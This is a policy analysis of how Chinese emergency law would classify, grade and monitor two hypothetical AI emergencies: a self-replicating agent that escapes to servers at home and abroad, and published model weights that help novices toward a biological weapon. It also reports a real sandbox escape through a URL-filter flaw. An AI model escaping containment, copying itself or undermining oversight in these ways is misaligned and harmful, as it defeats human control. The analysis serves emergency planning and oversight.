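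Case B is hard to classify as a public health incident because it involves no pathogen and no patient. The listed examples all involve a disease, a poison or an unsafe product. A model is at least two steps removed from these, because someone must first decide to misuse it and then succeed. If Case B counted as a public health incident, a leaked laboratory manual would too. Some officials might accept that for a sufficiently dangerous manual, but it stretches the category a long way.

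The public security category includes incidents involving foreign countries and sudden incidents that affect the stability of markets or society. Case A could come under either heading. Some of the agent's copies are running abroad, but a few foreign servers do not seem enough to make this mainly a foreign-related incident. Copies that manipulated share prices or flooded social media with inflammatory posts would clearly affect stability, but copies that just kept working would not. The agent may well have done things that would be criminal if a person did them, but the police would have no ordinary suspect.

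For Case B, public security is probably the most natural category in the long run, because the harm would come from a terrorist or another criminal. Chinese security specialists already make this connection. A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, recommends preventing the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, according to Concordia AI's summary. But in Case B nobody has even planned an attack, and the developer may have broken no law by publishing the weights.

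The Law's duties for public security incidents are also better suited to disputes between people than to dangerous software. Article 34 requires local governments and neighbourhood committees to mediate disputes that could set off such an incident. Under article 78, an organisation whose own problems caused one must quickly send a responsible person to the scene to calm people down. That might help with a protest at a factory gate, but it would do nothing about dangerous software stored on thousands of hard drives.

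Under the current text, Case A is best read as an accident, specifically a cybersecurity incident. Case B would become a public security incident if somebody began to plan an attack, and also a public health incident if people fell ill. Before that, it fits none of the four categories. This is an inference from the lists, but an official who wanted to act early could probably defend calling Case B an information security incident.

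### Whether the event must be sudden

Article 2 covers only events that "suddenly happen" (*turan fasheng*). Read strictly, this would exclude many AI events. Cheng Ying, a researcher at the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), said in 央视新闻's *从失控入侵到擅自行动，人工智能为何频频“闯祸”？* (2026) that abnormal behaviour by agents is hard to recognise in time and that people often discover the risk only when they trace events afterwards. Cheng added that regulators are left with very little time to respond. The agent in Case A might have been copying itself for weeks before anyone noticed.

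The strict reading seems wrong, because the plan's own lists include droughts, which can take months to develop. They also include clusters of unexplained illness, which may spread for some time before a doctor connects the patients, and data security incidents, which companies often discover late. A better reading is that an event is sudden if it takes the authorities by surprise and leaves them little time to act. Case A meets that test however old the first copy is.

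Case B is still difficult because only people's knowledge of the model has changed, whereas a drought gets worse until officials decide it has become an emergency. One could treat the discovery as the sudden event, as with a data leak that comes to light months later. The analogy is imperfect, because by then somebody has already taken the data.

Some losses of control may also have no identifiable beginning. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already tends to accelerate its own improvement, and that its speed and direction might come to exceed what humans can predict or control. If this happened over several generations of models, the Law would probably apply to particular incidents along the way, such as an escape or a failed shutdown, and not to the process as a whole.

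### Whether an unused capability "may cause" harm

The words "may cause" in article 2 refer to the harm, not the event. An accident or other listed event must have happened, but its consequences may still be to come.

A recent OpenAI incident shows the difference. 央视新闻 reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an isolated training environment exploited a flaw in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot outside. Something had clearly happened, though it would be hard to name anyone it harmed. Similarly, in Case A the agent has already escaped, but it is not yet clear what its copies will do. If officials judge that the copies could cause serious social harm, the words "may cause" allow them to act before the harm occurs.

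In Case B the harmful event, an attack, has not happened. The Law has other terms for dangers of this kind, including "source of danger" (*weixianyuan*). Article 33 requires county governments to investigate, register and assess sources of danger that could easily lead to natural disasters, accidents or public health incidents, and to order the organisations concerned to take precautions. Provincial and city governments must do the same for sources that could easily lead to a major or especially major incident of any category. The model in Case B fits this description much better than it fits the definition of an emergency incident. Because the Law has a separate term for things that are merely dangerous, the legislature seems unlikely to have meant "emergency incident" to include them.

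Section 3.2.2 of the 2025 Overall Plan requires the authorities to start an emergency response as soon as an incident has happened or they judge that one is going to happen. Under article 64 of the Law, local governments must also issue an alert when an incident is imminent or has become more likely, and publishing a model that helps novices build biological weapons arguably makes an attack more likely.

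But article 64 covers only natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents. So an official could issue an alert under that article if they expected the model to lead to an epidemic, but not if they expected a terrorist attack with the same pathogen. When a public security incident is about to happen, article 69 requires a report to the next level of government. The choice of category could therefore decide whether officials warn the public before an attack.

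So "may cause" probably does not extend to a capability that nobody has used. This may matter less than it seems, because article 33 appears to let a provincial government order the developer to stop distributing the weights as a precaution, even without an emergency, although the article does not mention software. The bigger problem is a slower response by more junior officials, since registering a source of danger is routine administrative work and would not by itself alert anyone senior.

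### Overlapping events and the case for a fifth category

Directly after the four lists, section 1.3 of the plan covers incidents that do not stay within one category. According to this section, different types of incident are often interlinked, may happen at the same time, and may lead to "secondary" or "derived" incidents. The plan does not define these two terms, but they usually refer to a chain of consequences, as when an earthquake causes a landslide, the landslide cuts off a town, and shortages there lead to unrest. Officials must analyse each situation individually and coordinate the response.

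The clause would be useful once an AI event began to cause damage. If a copy of the agent in Case A shut down a power station, officials could treat the cyber incident and the power failure as parts of one emergency. If somebody used the model in Case B to cause an outbreak, the police and the health authorities would both have a role from the start. One could argue that a fifth category is unnecessary, since nearly all the physical harm AI might do would fall under one of the existing four.

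Chinese specialists expect AI risks to spread in this way. In the 央视新闻 report, Cheng says that agents are closely connected with one another and with other systems, so a single fault can cascade along chains of tasks and suppliers and become a systemic risk. TC260 describes the new risks as "cross-domain" and warns that dangers in cyberspace are passing into the physical world. Concordia AI reports that experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, have called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and written that AI could amplify cyber and biological risks. These are technical and policy specialists, not lawyers, and they are concerned with how the risks arise and spread rather than which category of the Law would apply.

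Their descriptions nonetheless suggest two weaknesses in the overlap clause. It applies to incidents "of the above types", so it does not help with an event that has not yet entered any category, such as Case B. It also requires officials to coordinate but does not specify which of them leads. In a fast cascade, each agency could deal competently with its own part of the damage (the police with the unrest, the grid company with the power cut) while nobody was responsible for finding and stopping the agent.

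The argument for a new category starts from these weaknesses. The Strategist argues that Australia should make AI incidents an explicit category in its crisis framework, because handling them as cyber incidents would leave the leadership unclear, involve the wrong people and give them the wrong procedures. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, a January 2026 CAICT report on AI safety governance, offers some support from China. It finds that AI has more complex and varied carriers of risk than ordinary cybersecurity and data security, less mature defences and harder testing, and that traditional management mechanisms are difficult to adapt to it. However, the report calls for a systematic framework for industry, not a change to emergency law.

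A fifth category for AI would also have problems. The present four mostly describe what has happened, such as a flood, a fire or an epidemic, whereas "AI incident" would describe the technology involved. Cheng gives the example of an AI error that causes a robot to injure somebody. That is plainly an accident, and the factory's safety inspectors would know how to handle it. Fraud with AI-generated faces is plainly a crime. As more machines and services come to contain AI, a category based on the technology would cover a large share of ordinary emergencies unless it were carefully limited to unusual ones. Limiting it to loss of control and dangerous capability might work, but officials would then have to establish that control had been lost before they knew which rules applied.

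A new category would also require the legislature to amend the definition of an emergency incident, whose wording it kept when it revised the Law in 2024. It would be easier for the Central Committee and the State Council to add loss-of-control incidents to the Overall Plan's list of accidents, as the 2025 version did with cybersecurity incidents, without changing the Law's categories. That would remove most of the doubt about Case A and, because the category would stay the same, would keep the four severity grades and the colour warnings. The agencies could also settle the question in a special or departmental plan. The timing is fairly good for such changes. In a March 2026 notice, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau said that a new national round of writing and revising emergency plans was under way, and asked the city's departments to finish most of their revisions by the end of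 the year.

Adding "dangerous AI models" to the list of accidents would not be enough to cover Case B, because discovering a capability would still not be an accident, just as listing nuclear accidents does not turn every badly designed reactor into one. The plan would have to specify which discoveries the authorities should treat as an emergency, for example a confirmed finding that a model with published weights gives novices substantial help towards a weapon capable of mass casualties. Somebody would then have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and different agencies have the relevant knowledge of AI and of pathogens.

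## Severity grades, warning colours and response levels

After officials categorise an event, they have to decide how serious it is. Chinese emergency law has three scales for this, which are easy to confuse because each has four steps and the first is the highest. The severity grade measures how bad an incident is, the warning level measures how threatening an expected incident is, and the response level indicates how strongly the authorities mobilise.

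The same event can rank differently on the three scales. In July 2024 the National Disaster Reduction Commission activated a level-four response to flooding in Henan province and sent a team to help local governments, according to China Daily's *China activates emergency responses in central, northwestern provinces* (2024). Level four is the lowest response level, but it describes only how much the central authorities were doing, so the flood itself could have had a higher severity grade.

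### What each scale measures and triggers

Article 3 of the Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four *severity grades* based on social harm, the extent of the effects and similar factors: especially major, major, relatively major and ordinary. The Law contains no numerical thresholds and leaves the State Council, or a department it designates, to set them. A 2026 draft law on natural disasters keeps this arrangement. Under the 2025 Overall Plan, officials use the grade when reporting an incident and deciding who should handle it. Provinces normally command the response to incidents in the top two grades, cities handle relatively major ones, and counties handle ordinary ones.

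*Warning levels* apply to the same three categories, but only to incidents that officials can foresee. Article 63 bases them on how urgent the situation is, how it is developing and how much harm it may cause. Red is the highest level, followed by orange, yellow and blue. The State Council or a designated department again sets the criteria, and local governments issue the alerts.

After a blue or yellow alert, the local government must start its emergency plan, step up monitoring, and have specialists keep reassessing how likely the incident is and how severe it might be. After an orange or red alert, it must also take one or more steps such as putting rescue teams on standby, guarding important infrastructure or moving people out of danger. Article 70 requires the government to cancel the alert at once if the facts show that the incident cannot happen or the danger has passed, which should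 limit how long a mistaken warning lasts.

*Response levels* run from one to four. Article 71 bases them on an incident's nature and characteristics, the harm it may cause and the extent of its effects. The State Council or a designated department sets the criteria, and governments at county level and above set the levels in their own plans. Article 72 requires a government starting a response to specify the level, the expected duration and the measures it will take. The emergency powers in articles 73 and 74 are the same at every level, so the plans determine how a level-one response goes beyond a level-four response. A high warning does not automatically trigger a high response. For example, Zhengzhou received red rainstorm warnings in July 2021 but mobilised too late.

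Public security incidents, such as terrorist attacks and riots, only partly fit this scheme. They have no colour warnings, and the 2025 Overall Plan does not identify the separate rules for grading them. Response levels still apply, because article 71 covers emergency incidents of every category and article 74 requires the government to start a response as soon as a public security incident happens.

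Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that the 2021 version based response levels on the degree of harm, and that in December 2023 the drafters changed this to the harm an incident "may cause", the wording now in article 71. The 2025 Overall Plan, published after the revised Law took effect, goes back to "degree of harm" for national response levels. The difference could matter for AI, since an official who wanted to wait for damage could cite the plan and one who wanted to act early could cite the Law. The Law should prevail, but an official in a hurry is probably more likely to consult the plan.

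### Thresholds that count deaths and losses

The State Council's 2007 rules on reporting and investigating production accidents (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*) set the clearest numerical thresholds. An accident reaches a grade if it meets any one of that grade's three conditions.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic losses (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
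| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Relatively major | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million |

These rules apply only to accidents in the course of production or business that hurt people or cause direct losses, so a near miss has no grade. They also exclude accidents at nuclear facilities, where a serious failure may threaten far more people than it has yet injured.

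An emergency can receive the highest grade without being a catastrophe as Zhang and colleagues define it. One hundred million yuan is about 14 million US dollars, while their threshold for damage is in the billions. They describe their definition as consistent with the top tier of the national disaster relief plan, which the government revised in 2024. They call this an incident tier, but the plan's tiers are response levels, which determine how much relief the central authorities organise and do not grade the disaster itself.

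Local governments set their own thresholds for the same kind of response. In Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, a level-one relief response begins at 20 deaths, or when 100,000 people have to move or need urgent help. A flood that killed 25 people there would trigger the city's highest relief response, but an explosion that killed 25 people at a Baotou steelworks would be classed as a major accident, the second-highest grade. The results differ because relief levels are based on how much help survivors need, while accident grades are based on how bad the accident was.

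For digital incidents, officials count other things. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents on 8 December 2023, as Global Times' *China releases document for soliciting opinions on management of cybersecurity incident reporting* (2023) records. Under the grading guide attached to the draft, an incident is normally especially major if it meets any one of a list of conditions. They include:

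- an interruption of six hours or more to the whole of a critical information system;
- disruption to the water, power, heating or transport of more than 10 million people;
- a leak of personal information about more than 100 million people;
- direct economic losses of more than 100 million yuan.

An incident can meet these conditions without causing any deaths, which makes the guide more useful for AI than the accident rules. Most of the conditions still measure damage that has already happened, but the loss or theft of important data qualifies if it poses an especially serious *threat* to national security and social stability.

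### The four incident levels in TC260's guide

TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services has its own severity scale. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024), a regulatory database entry, translates the four levels in the December 2024 draft as "particularly severe, severe, moderate, and general". These look like the Law's four severity grades in another translation. The final version of September 2025 also has four levels. According to MLex, an incident's level depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the size of the business losses and the harm to society.

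Under the guide, companies should report incidents of "Level 3 and above" immediately and may report lower ones routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). If level one is the highest, as in the Law, only the lowest of the four levels is exempt from immediate reporting.

An example from the draft supports that reading. In *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, Werner (2024) suggests that a "Grade 1" incident could involve a manipulated model, or harmful content that disrupts public safety. The draft's case studies, as Werner describes them, are milder and include discriminatory content, false information and an AI system that gave misleading medical advice.

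This scale is sensible for a company that runs a chatbot. The company can estimate importance and business losses on the first day, and a leak from a service with millions of users deserves more attention than one from an internal test. But business losses are a poor measure of danger to anyone outside the company, since a billing fault could cost a developer more than the escape of an agent.

### Grading Case A

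No Chinese authority has graded an event like Case A, in which an agent copies itself to servers in three provinces and abroad, so what follows is an inference from the texts.

**Severity.** Case A fits best in the accident category, as a cybersecurity incident. It would be ordinary at most under the thresholds in the 2007 rules, because there are no deaths or injuries and the only obvious loss is the bill for the rented servers. If the company later had to suspend its main product for a month, it might claim losses of more than 100 million yuan. The accident would then be graded especially major if officials accepted lost revenue as a direct loss, although the higher grade would have little to do with danger.

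The draft cybersecurity guide gives officials more discretion. The agent has not shut down a website or cut off anyone's electricity, so it does not meet the guide's conditions about outages. However, its weights have left the company's systems without permission. If officials treated the weights as important data and judged the threat to be especially serious, Case A would reach the top grade before it had hurt anyone. They would have to make both judgements in the first hours, when the company might not know what the copies could do. Case A could therefore be graded anywhere from ordinary to especially major, depending largely on how the weights are classified.

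The company would make the first assessment on TC260's scale. It would probably rate the affected model as important, its business losses as small and the social harm as nonexistent so far. Those ratings point to level three or four. The company should report immediately only at level three, so a company that would rather not report has a reason to choose level four.

**Warning.** The escape has already happened, so a warning would cover what the copies might do next, such as interfering with a power company. Article 63's criteria suit this situation much better than a casualty count. The matter is urgent and the trend is bad because the copies are still spreading, and the possible harm is uncertain but could be very large. An orange alert seems reasonable, or a red one if the copies began to probe important systems. Either would support useful preparations, such as guarding infrastructure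 and putting technical teams on standby.

Article 63 does not, however, specify how to combine its three criteria, so one official might issue a high warning because the harm is uncertain, while another might wait for the same reason. The outcome of Case A would depend on this choice, and only more detailed criteria from the State Council or a department could settle which is correct.

Article 72 requires the responsible government to start a response immediately after an incident, but the level depends on the plan it uses. If that plan sets levels by outages and losses, Case A would start at level four or might not qualify for any level. Article 71's criteria support a higher level, because the incident is of a new kind, crosses provincial borders and may cause serious harm. Officials could easily defend a level-two response on those criteria, though it would be harder to defend to a superior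 who had only the plan's table of numbers.

### Grading Case B

Case B, in which a developer discovers that its published model helps novices towards a biological weapon, has no severity grade on the most natural reading, because no incident has happened yet. Even if an official called it an information security incident, the grade would again be ordinary at most. Nobody has died or lost money, and nobody has stolen any data, because the developer released the weights itself. A factory fire that killed three people would get a higher grade, even though the model might help somebody kill thousands.

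TC260's scale is no better suited to Case B, because the guide is for companies that provide AI services and the developer's own service may be working perfectly. The developer's business losses might even be smaller if it kept quiet about the discovery than if it withdrew the model.

Officials can at least rate the danger on the warning scale, provided that they expect a public health incident. The possible harm is about as high as the scale can measure. The trend is also bad, because more people download the weights every day and some of them may remove whatever safeguards the model has. The case for urgency is weaker, because nobody is known to be planning an attack and none may ever come. A yellow alert might fit best. It would have specialists assess how likely an attack is, using capability tests among other evidence, and it would not require an evacuation when there is no particular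 place to evacuate.

If officials instead expected a terrorist attack, the Law would provide no warning colours. Case B would also have no response level until officials judged that an incident was about to happen. The difference between the categories would then matter less, because response levels apply to all of them. But by that point the authorities would be responding to an attack, and the best time to act, soon after the developer's discovery, would have passed.

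### Raising the response for extreme events

The 2025 Overall Plan seems to allow for the possibility that a table of thresholds can fail in an unusual emergency. Section 3.3.2 instructs officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary. How much this helps depends on where the instruction comes in the procedure.

The same paragraph first requires Party committees, governments and their departments to start a response under their emergency plans as soon as an incident has happened, and then to adjust the level as the situation develops. The instruction on extreme events comes next, and its verb (*tiji*) means to move something up a level. The instruction therefore appears to assume that an incident has occurred and that a response has begun, or is about to begin, at a lower level.

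This would be valuable in Case A because Hangzhou could open a level-four response under its cybersecurity plan, then raise it to level two or one without waiting for losses to reach a threshold. The measures could still be proportionate even if the incident had hurt nobody, since under article 10 of the Law, proportionality depends on the harm an incident may cause.

The instruction does not change the severity grade, though. The plan uses an initial judgement of severity to decide whether a province, a city or a county should take command. A county could therefore raise its response to level one and still be in command of the effort to stop an AI agent. It could ask higher authorities for help, and the spread of the copies across provinces would be a separate reason for them to step in, but raising the response level would not itself lead to either.

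The plan also does not define an extreme event or name anyone to identify one. "Improbable" is a particularly awkward test. It presumably refers to how likely an event seemed beforehand, since an event that has happened is no longer improbable. AI escapes may soon fail that test because so many developers have now reported them. A literal reading could then perversely lead officials to take the danger less seriously because it had become more common.

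Officials also have personal reasons to hesitate. Section 5.6 of the plan provides for rewards for outstanding work in an emergency and punishment for breaking the rules. It does not protect an official who raises the response level in good faith, closes several data centres and turns out to be wrong. The word "decisively" helps such an official justify the decision, but perhaps not enough to make it worth risking a career.

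The instruction does almost nothing in Case B, because there is no response to raise. Section 3.3.1 may help more. It requires immediate reporting of any event that may develop into a major or especially major incident, regardless of the grading standards, so it could bring a dangerous event to the attention of people senior enough to raise the response. But the section applies only to an "event", and an official could argue that a discovery about a model is not one.

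The extreme-events instruction therefore fills part of the gap by allowing a strong response to an AI incident that has caused no measurable harm. But this depends on someone senior recognising the danger, and thresholds are useful largely because they save a duty officer from having to make that judgement alone.

### What thresholds for AI could measure

Thresholds for AI would have to measure danger as well as damage, as some Chinese rules already do. An older national plan for production accidents, written under the 2005 overall plan, includes accidents that endanger the lives of 30 or more people in its top grade, alongside those that kill 30 or more. The official grading of data security incidents at banks and insurers goes further and treats any incident in which "core data" is leaked, destroyed or illegally obtained as especially major, whatever happens afterwards.

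A ministry might not need a new law to set such thresholds. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents cites the Emergency Response Law as one of its legal bases and sets four grades for its own field. TC260 grades incidents in its emergency guide and has begun to grade AI risks more generally. According to Zhang and colleagues, the committee's safety framework assesses risks by application scenario, scale and level of intelligence.

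The measures below are a sketch of what an AI plan could use. They are inferences, except where a source is named.

Officials could measure how far an AI system has spread by counting copies, servers, provinces and countries. The growth rate would probably be more informative than the total, because investigators can count only the copies they have found. If ten known copies doubled every six hours, there would be 160 after a day and 2,560 after two. A threshold based on doubling time would trigger a response on the first day, whereas one set at a thousand copies would trigger it on the second.

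*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first classifies incidents by how hard it would be to recover control, separating cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. It then matches containment measures to severity classes. For an AI that deliberately undermines human control, the measures for the lowest class are closer monitoring and targeted isolation. Those for the next class are shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating internationally.

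A severity scale that included reversibility would clearly separate the two cases and rank Case B much higher than a count of deaths does. Officials might still recover control in Case A if they found the copies early, but in Case B they could not recall the weights even on the first day.

**Capability.** The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. An emergency plan could connect these to the Law's alerts. For example, a confirmed red-line capability in a model with published weights could justify at least an orange alert. The colours would not match exactly, because the framework's yellow line concerns what a model can do, while the Law's yellow alert concerns an expected incident. A dangerous model kept inside a laboratory might cross a red line without justifying any public alert.

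The draft cybersecurity guide measures severity by hours of interruption and the number of people affected. For an AI agent, it would make sense to count the systems it has gained access to as well as those it has interrupted, because an agent that controls the power supply of 10 million people is an emergency even if it hasn't cut the power.

These measures would be harder to agree on than deaths. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they covered different ranges of outcomes. It also looked at defence, aviation and nuclear power, but found no definition there that settled the matter for AI. It proposed three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", "bounded" and "strict". A Chinese ministry would have to do similar work before it could put numbers in a table of severity grades.

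Casualty thresholds also have advantages. Deaths are relatively easy to count and hard for officials to hide, whereas a capability test can be wrong and experts may disagree about what it means. If the thresholds were too low, officials would receive so many alerts about AI that they might begin to ignore them.

One way to reduce the problem would be to leave the severity grades mostly as they are and use the measures of danger for warnings and responses. This would not require amending the Law, because Articles 63 and 71 already allow for harm that has not yet happened. California's Senate Bill 53 takes a similar approach to reporting. According to Zhang and colleagues, it gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

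But the severity grade also decides who takes command, so the plan would need one more rule. For instance, it could require officials to treat an AI incident as major for the purposes of command as soon as it reaches a level-two response. Otherwise a county could be left in command of a national emergency because the incident had not yet caused any deaths.

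## Monitoring for danger before harm occurs

Thresholds for AI would be useful only if someone took the measurements in time. The Law requires officials and organisations to look for danger in advance, but its methods suit dams and chemical plants better than software. Under the most developed proposal for AI, developers would test their own models for dangerous abilities and commit beforehand to how they will respond to the results. Few Chinese developers publish such tests so far.

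### Registers, self-inspection and monitoring networks

The registers that local governments keep under article 33 cover dangerous areas, such as an unstable hillside, and sources of danger, such as a chemical store. Officials must inspect these regularly. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that in December 2023 legislators added a duty to update the register. Governments must also feed the entries into the emergency information system and publish them promptly. Publication makes sense for a chemical store because neighbours can then keep their distance, but publishing an entry for the model in Case B, which helps novices work towards a biological weapon, would show terrorists which file to download.

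Besides assessing its own hazards, every organisation must check under article 35 that its precautions are working and remove hidden dangers promptly. It must also report possible incidents and its precautions to the authorities, as the rules require. Article 36 also requires mines, smelters, building firms and handlers of dangerous materials to write specific emergency plans and keep rescue equipment, but it does not list AI developers. Since article 35 doesn't define a hazard, a developer could read it as covering physical risks, such as faulty wiring in a server room, without requiring any tests of its models.

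Under article 58, governments set up monitoring networks. They build databases, choose monitoring points, decide what to measure, and assign staff and equipment. The article covers natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents, but not public security incidents. It would probably cover an escaped agent as an accident, but it would not cover a model that might help terrorists if officials expected the result to be a public security incident. The 2025 Overall Plan partly fills this gap by listing AI security among the things to monitor, whatever the category. Article 59 could also help, because it links the government's information systems with those of "key enterprises", a term that could include large AI developers.

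Article 62 then requires local governments to analyse hidden dangers and monitoring data promptly and, when necessary, to bring together officials, technicians and academics to assess how likely an incident is and what effects it could have. If they think a major or especially major incident is possible, they must immediately report it to the next higher level of government. They must also notify the local garrison and any neighbouring areas at risk, and take preventive measures.

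This procedure has two weak points for AI. First, officials decide when expert advice is necessary, and an official who knows little about AI may not realise that it is. Hangzhou could find experts quickly, but a rural county with a large data centre might have none. Second, the duty to report upwards depends on the expected severity grade, which is hard to determine for an AI incident that may never injure anyone.

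### What a hazard register would list for AI

The Law does not specify what would count as a source of danger for software, so any answer is an inference. The plausible candidates are data centres, developers and models.

Data centres fit the existing register most easily, because they have addresses and inspectors can visit them, but they would be more useful as monitoring points under article 58. Each one runs programs for many customers, and a dangerous model can quickly move to another, so a register of data centres would be a poor record of where the danger is. In Case A, where an agent copies itself to rented servers, the companies renting out those servers might be the first to notice strange accounts or a sudden demand for computing power.

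A developer also has an address and can obey an order to take precautions. It usually knows more about its models than any official does. However, a company may have one dangerous model and dozens of harmless ones, and an entry for the company would not distinguish between them. The entry would also be of little use once other people had downloaded and altered a model.

The model itself is the best candidate for the register, because it has the dangerous ability and experts can test it. The register could list each sufficiently capable model as the source of danger and its developer as the organisation responsible, much as it might list a storage tank and its owner. This works well while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, but not in Case B, where the weights are already public. The model would have to be listed before release for the entry to do much good.

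### Frontier safety policies

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a proposal for finding such models in time, which they revised for an academic conference in June 2026. The proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt a *frontier safety policy*, a document that sets out in advance how they will look for dangerous abilities and respond to them.

The policy works as a set of if-then commitments. The developer defines thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risks without additional safeguards. It decides beforehand which safeguards each threshold requires, commits to testing its models against the thresholds at set intervals, and plans for emergencies. A model that poses a moderate risk might need filters on what users can ask and what it can answer. A more dangerous one might need much tighter security around its weights, or the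 developer might have to pause its release.

People who disagree about whether a danger is imminent can still agree in advance on a policy that applies only if a model passes a certain test. Deciding in advance also leaves the company less room to invent excuses if the result arrives shortly before a profitable launch.

Some tests consist of questions about dangerous knowledge, while others give an AI agent a long, multi-step task. "Human uplift" studies measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with other tools. For Case B, researchers could compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. If the model made a substantial difference, a policy could rule out publishing its weights. The developer would learn of the danger before release, when it could still keep the model on its own servers.

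Zhang and colleagues assign these commitments to the first two phases of Chinese emergency management. Thresholds and planned safeguards belong to prevention and preparedness, and regular testing belongs to monitoring and early warning. They compare the tests to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity. The comparison is helpful but imperfect because a developer can delay a dangerous model, while seismologists can't prevent an earthquake. A developer can also choose an easy test.

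They recommend other measures for the same two phases:

- Companies would share information about threats and expected improvements in capability, and set up channels for disclosing incidents to the authorities.
- Researchers would develop standard tests, so that results from different companies were comparable.
- Developers would watch for suspicious requests from users, as OpenAI has done to stop scams and malware campaigns.
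- The authorities would work with computing providers to look for signs that an AI was replicating itself.

The last of these would be the most useful in Case A. Monitoring users' requests would help a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it would not help with published weights, because people running their own copies do not send their requests to the developer.

The proposal fits the Law rather well because Article 35 already requires hazard assessment, precautions and reporting. A regulator could therefore treat a frontier safety policy as the way an AI developer meets that duty. This is also an inference, and Article 35 alone would not specify which tests a developer must run or what level of danger is unacceptable.

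### Where the policies would enter model registration

China already registers many AI models. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 interim rules, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A recommended national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what to check in the assessment.

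The procedure has two steps, and Zhang and colleagues propose an addition to each. In the first step, a provider must keep documents showing that its training data was compliant, that it followed the rules for labelling data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the model in use. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy that, at a minimum, identifies several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities and specifies the safeguards for each.

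The model must then pass tests for 31 risks covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues would add tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing set, and have developers report the results. Approval would depend on both the policy and the tests. Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for each level of risk.

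This has some precedent in China. A February 2024 draft of the security requirements told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that replicate themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The government could also use the registration procedure without creating a new agency or waiting for an AI law, although Zhang and colleagues think a law would provide a firmer basis.

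The procedure's main drawback is its timing. It applies to services for the public, so it seems to miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI models that escaped in 2026 did so during testing and training, so a check before public release would have come too late. The policies could cover the period before release, since Zhang and colleagues want them to reduce risk throughout research and development. But a regulator who first sees the policy when the company applies to launch a product would have to rely on the company's account of what happened before then.

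Zhang and colleagues admit several other limits. The policies mainly address risks that people can anticipate and measure, so they may fail against the most novel ones. They also depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their promises. Government supervision can make the requirements rigid, while companies left to supervise themselves may hide or under-report problems. The policies also contribute little to response and recovery.

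In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make the policies compulsory, which seems right for competition within China. A Chinese rule would do less about competition with American companies, and Chinese officials might well hesitate to adopt one for the same reason that Anthropic dropped its commitment.

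### Yellow lines and red lines

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is a Chinese template for such policies. It sets yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risk, and it recommends checking for risk throughout a model's life. Before training, developers would predict a model's abilities from the size of the planned training run. They would then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

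Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the lines to divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a model in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The laboratory assigns a model to a zone by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

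The laboratory applied this method to recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. All the models were in the green or yellow zone, and none had crossed a red line. The result was reassuring in July 2025, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

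In February 2026, the laboratory's researchers revised this work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which assesses five areas in more detail, partly in response to the spread of AI agents. The five include self-replication, which is relevant to Case A, but not biological or chemical risks, so the 2025 assessment remains more relevant to Case B. The framework has also moved from version F1.0 to F1.5, which the project's website, AI45 Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes as an incremental update.

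The framework is voluntary. It calls for developers to suspend work on a model that tests in the red zone, but it cannot compel them to do so or give officials the power to intervene. To act on a test result, an official would need a legal basis in the Law or in AI regulation.

### How many developers publish their tests

A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues. The survey predates their June 2026 paper, so the number may have risen since.

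Formal policies were rarer still. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the paper. Companies outside China also broke this promise, since eight of the summit's twenty signatories had not published one. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, which include testing models before release. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025.

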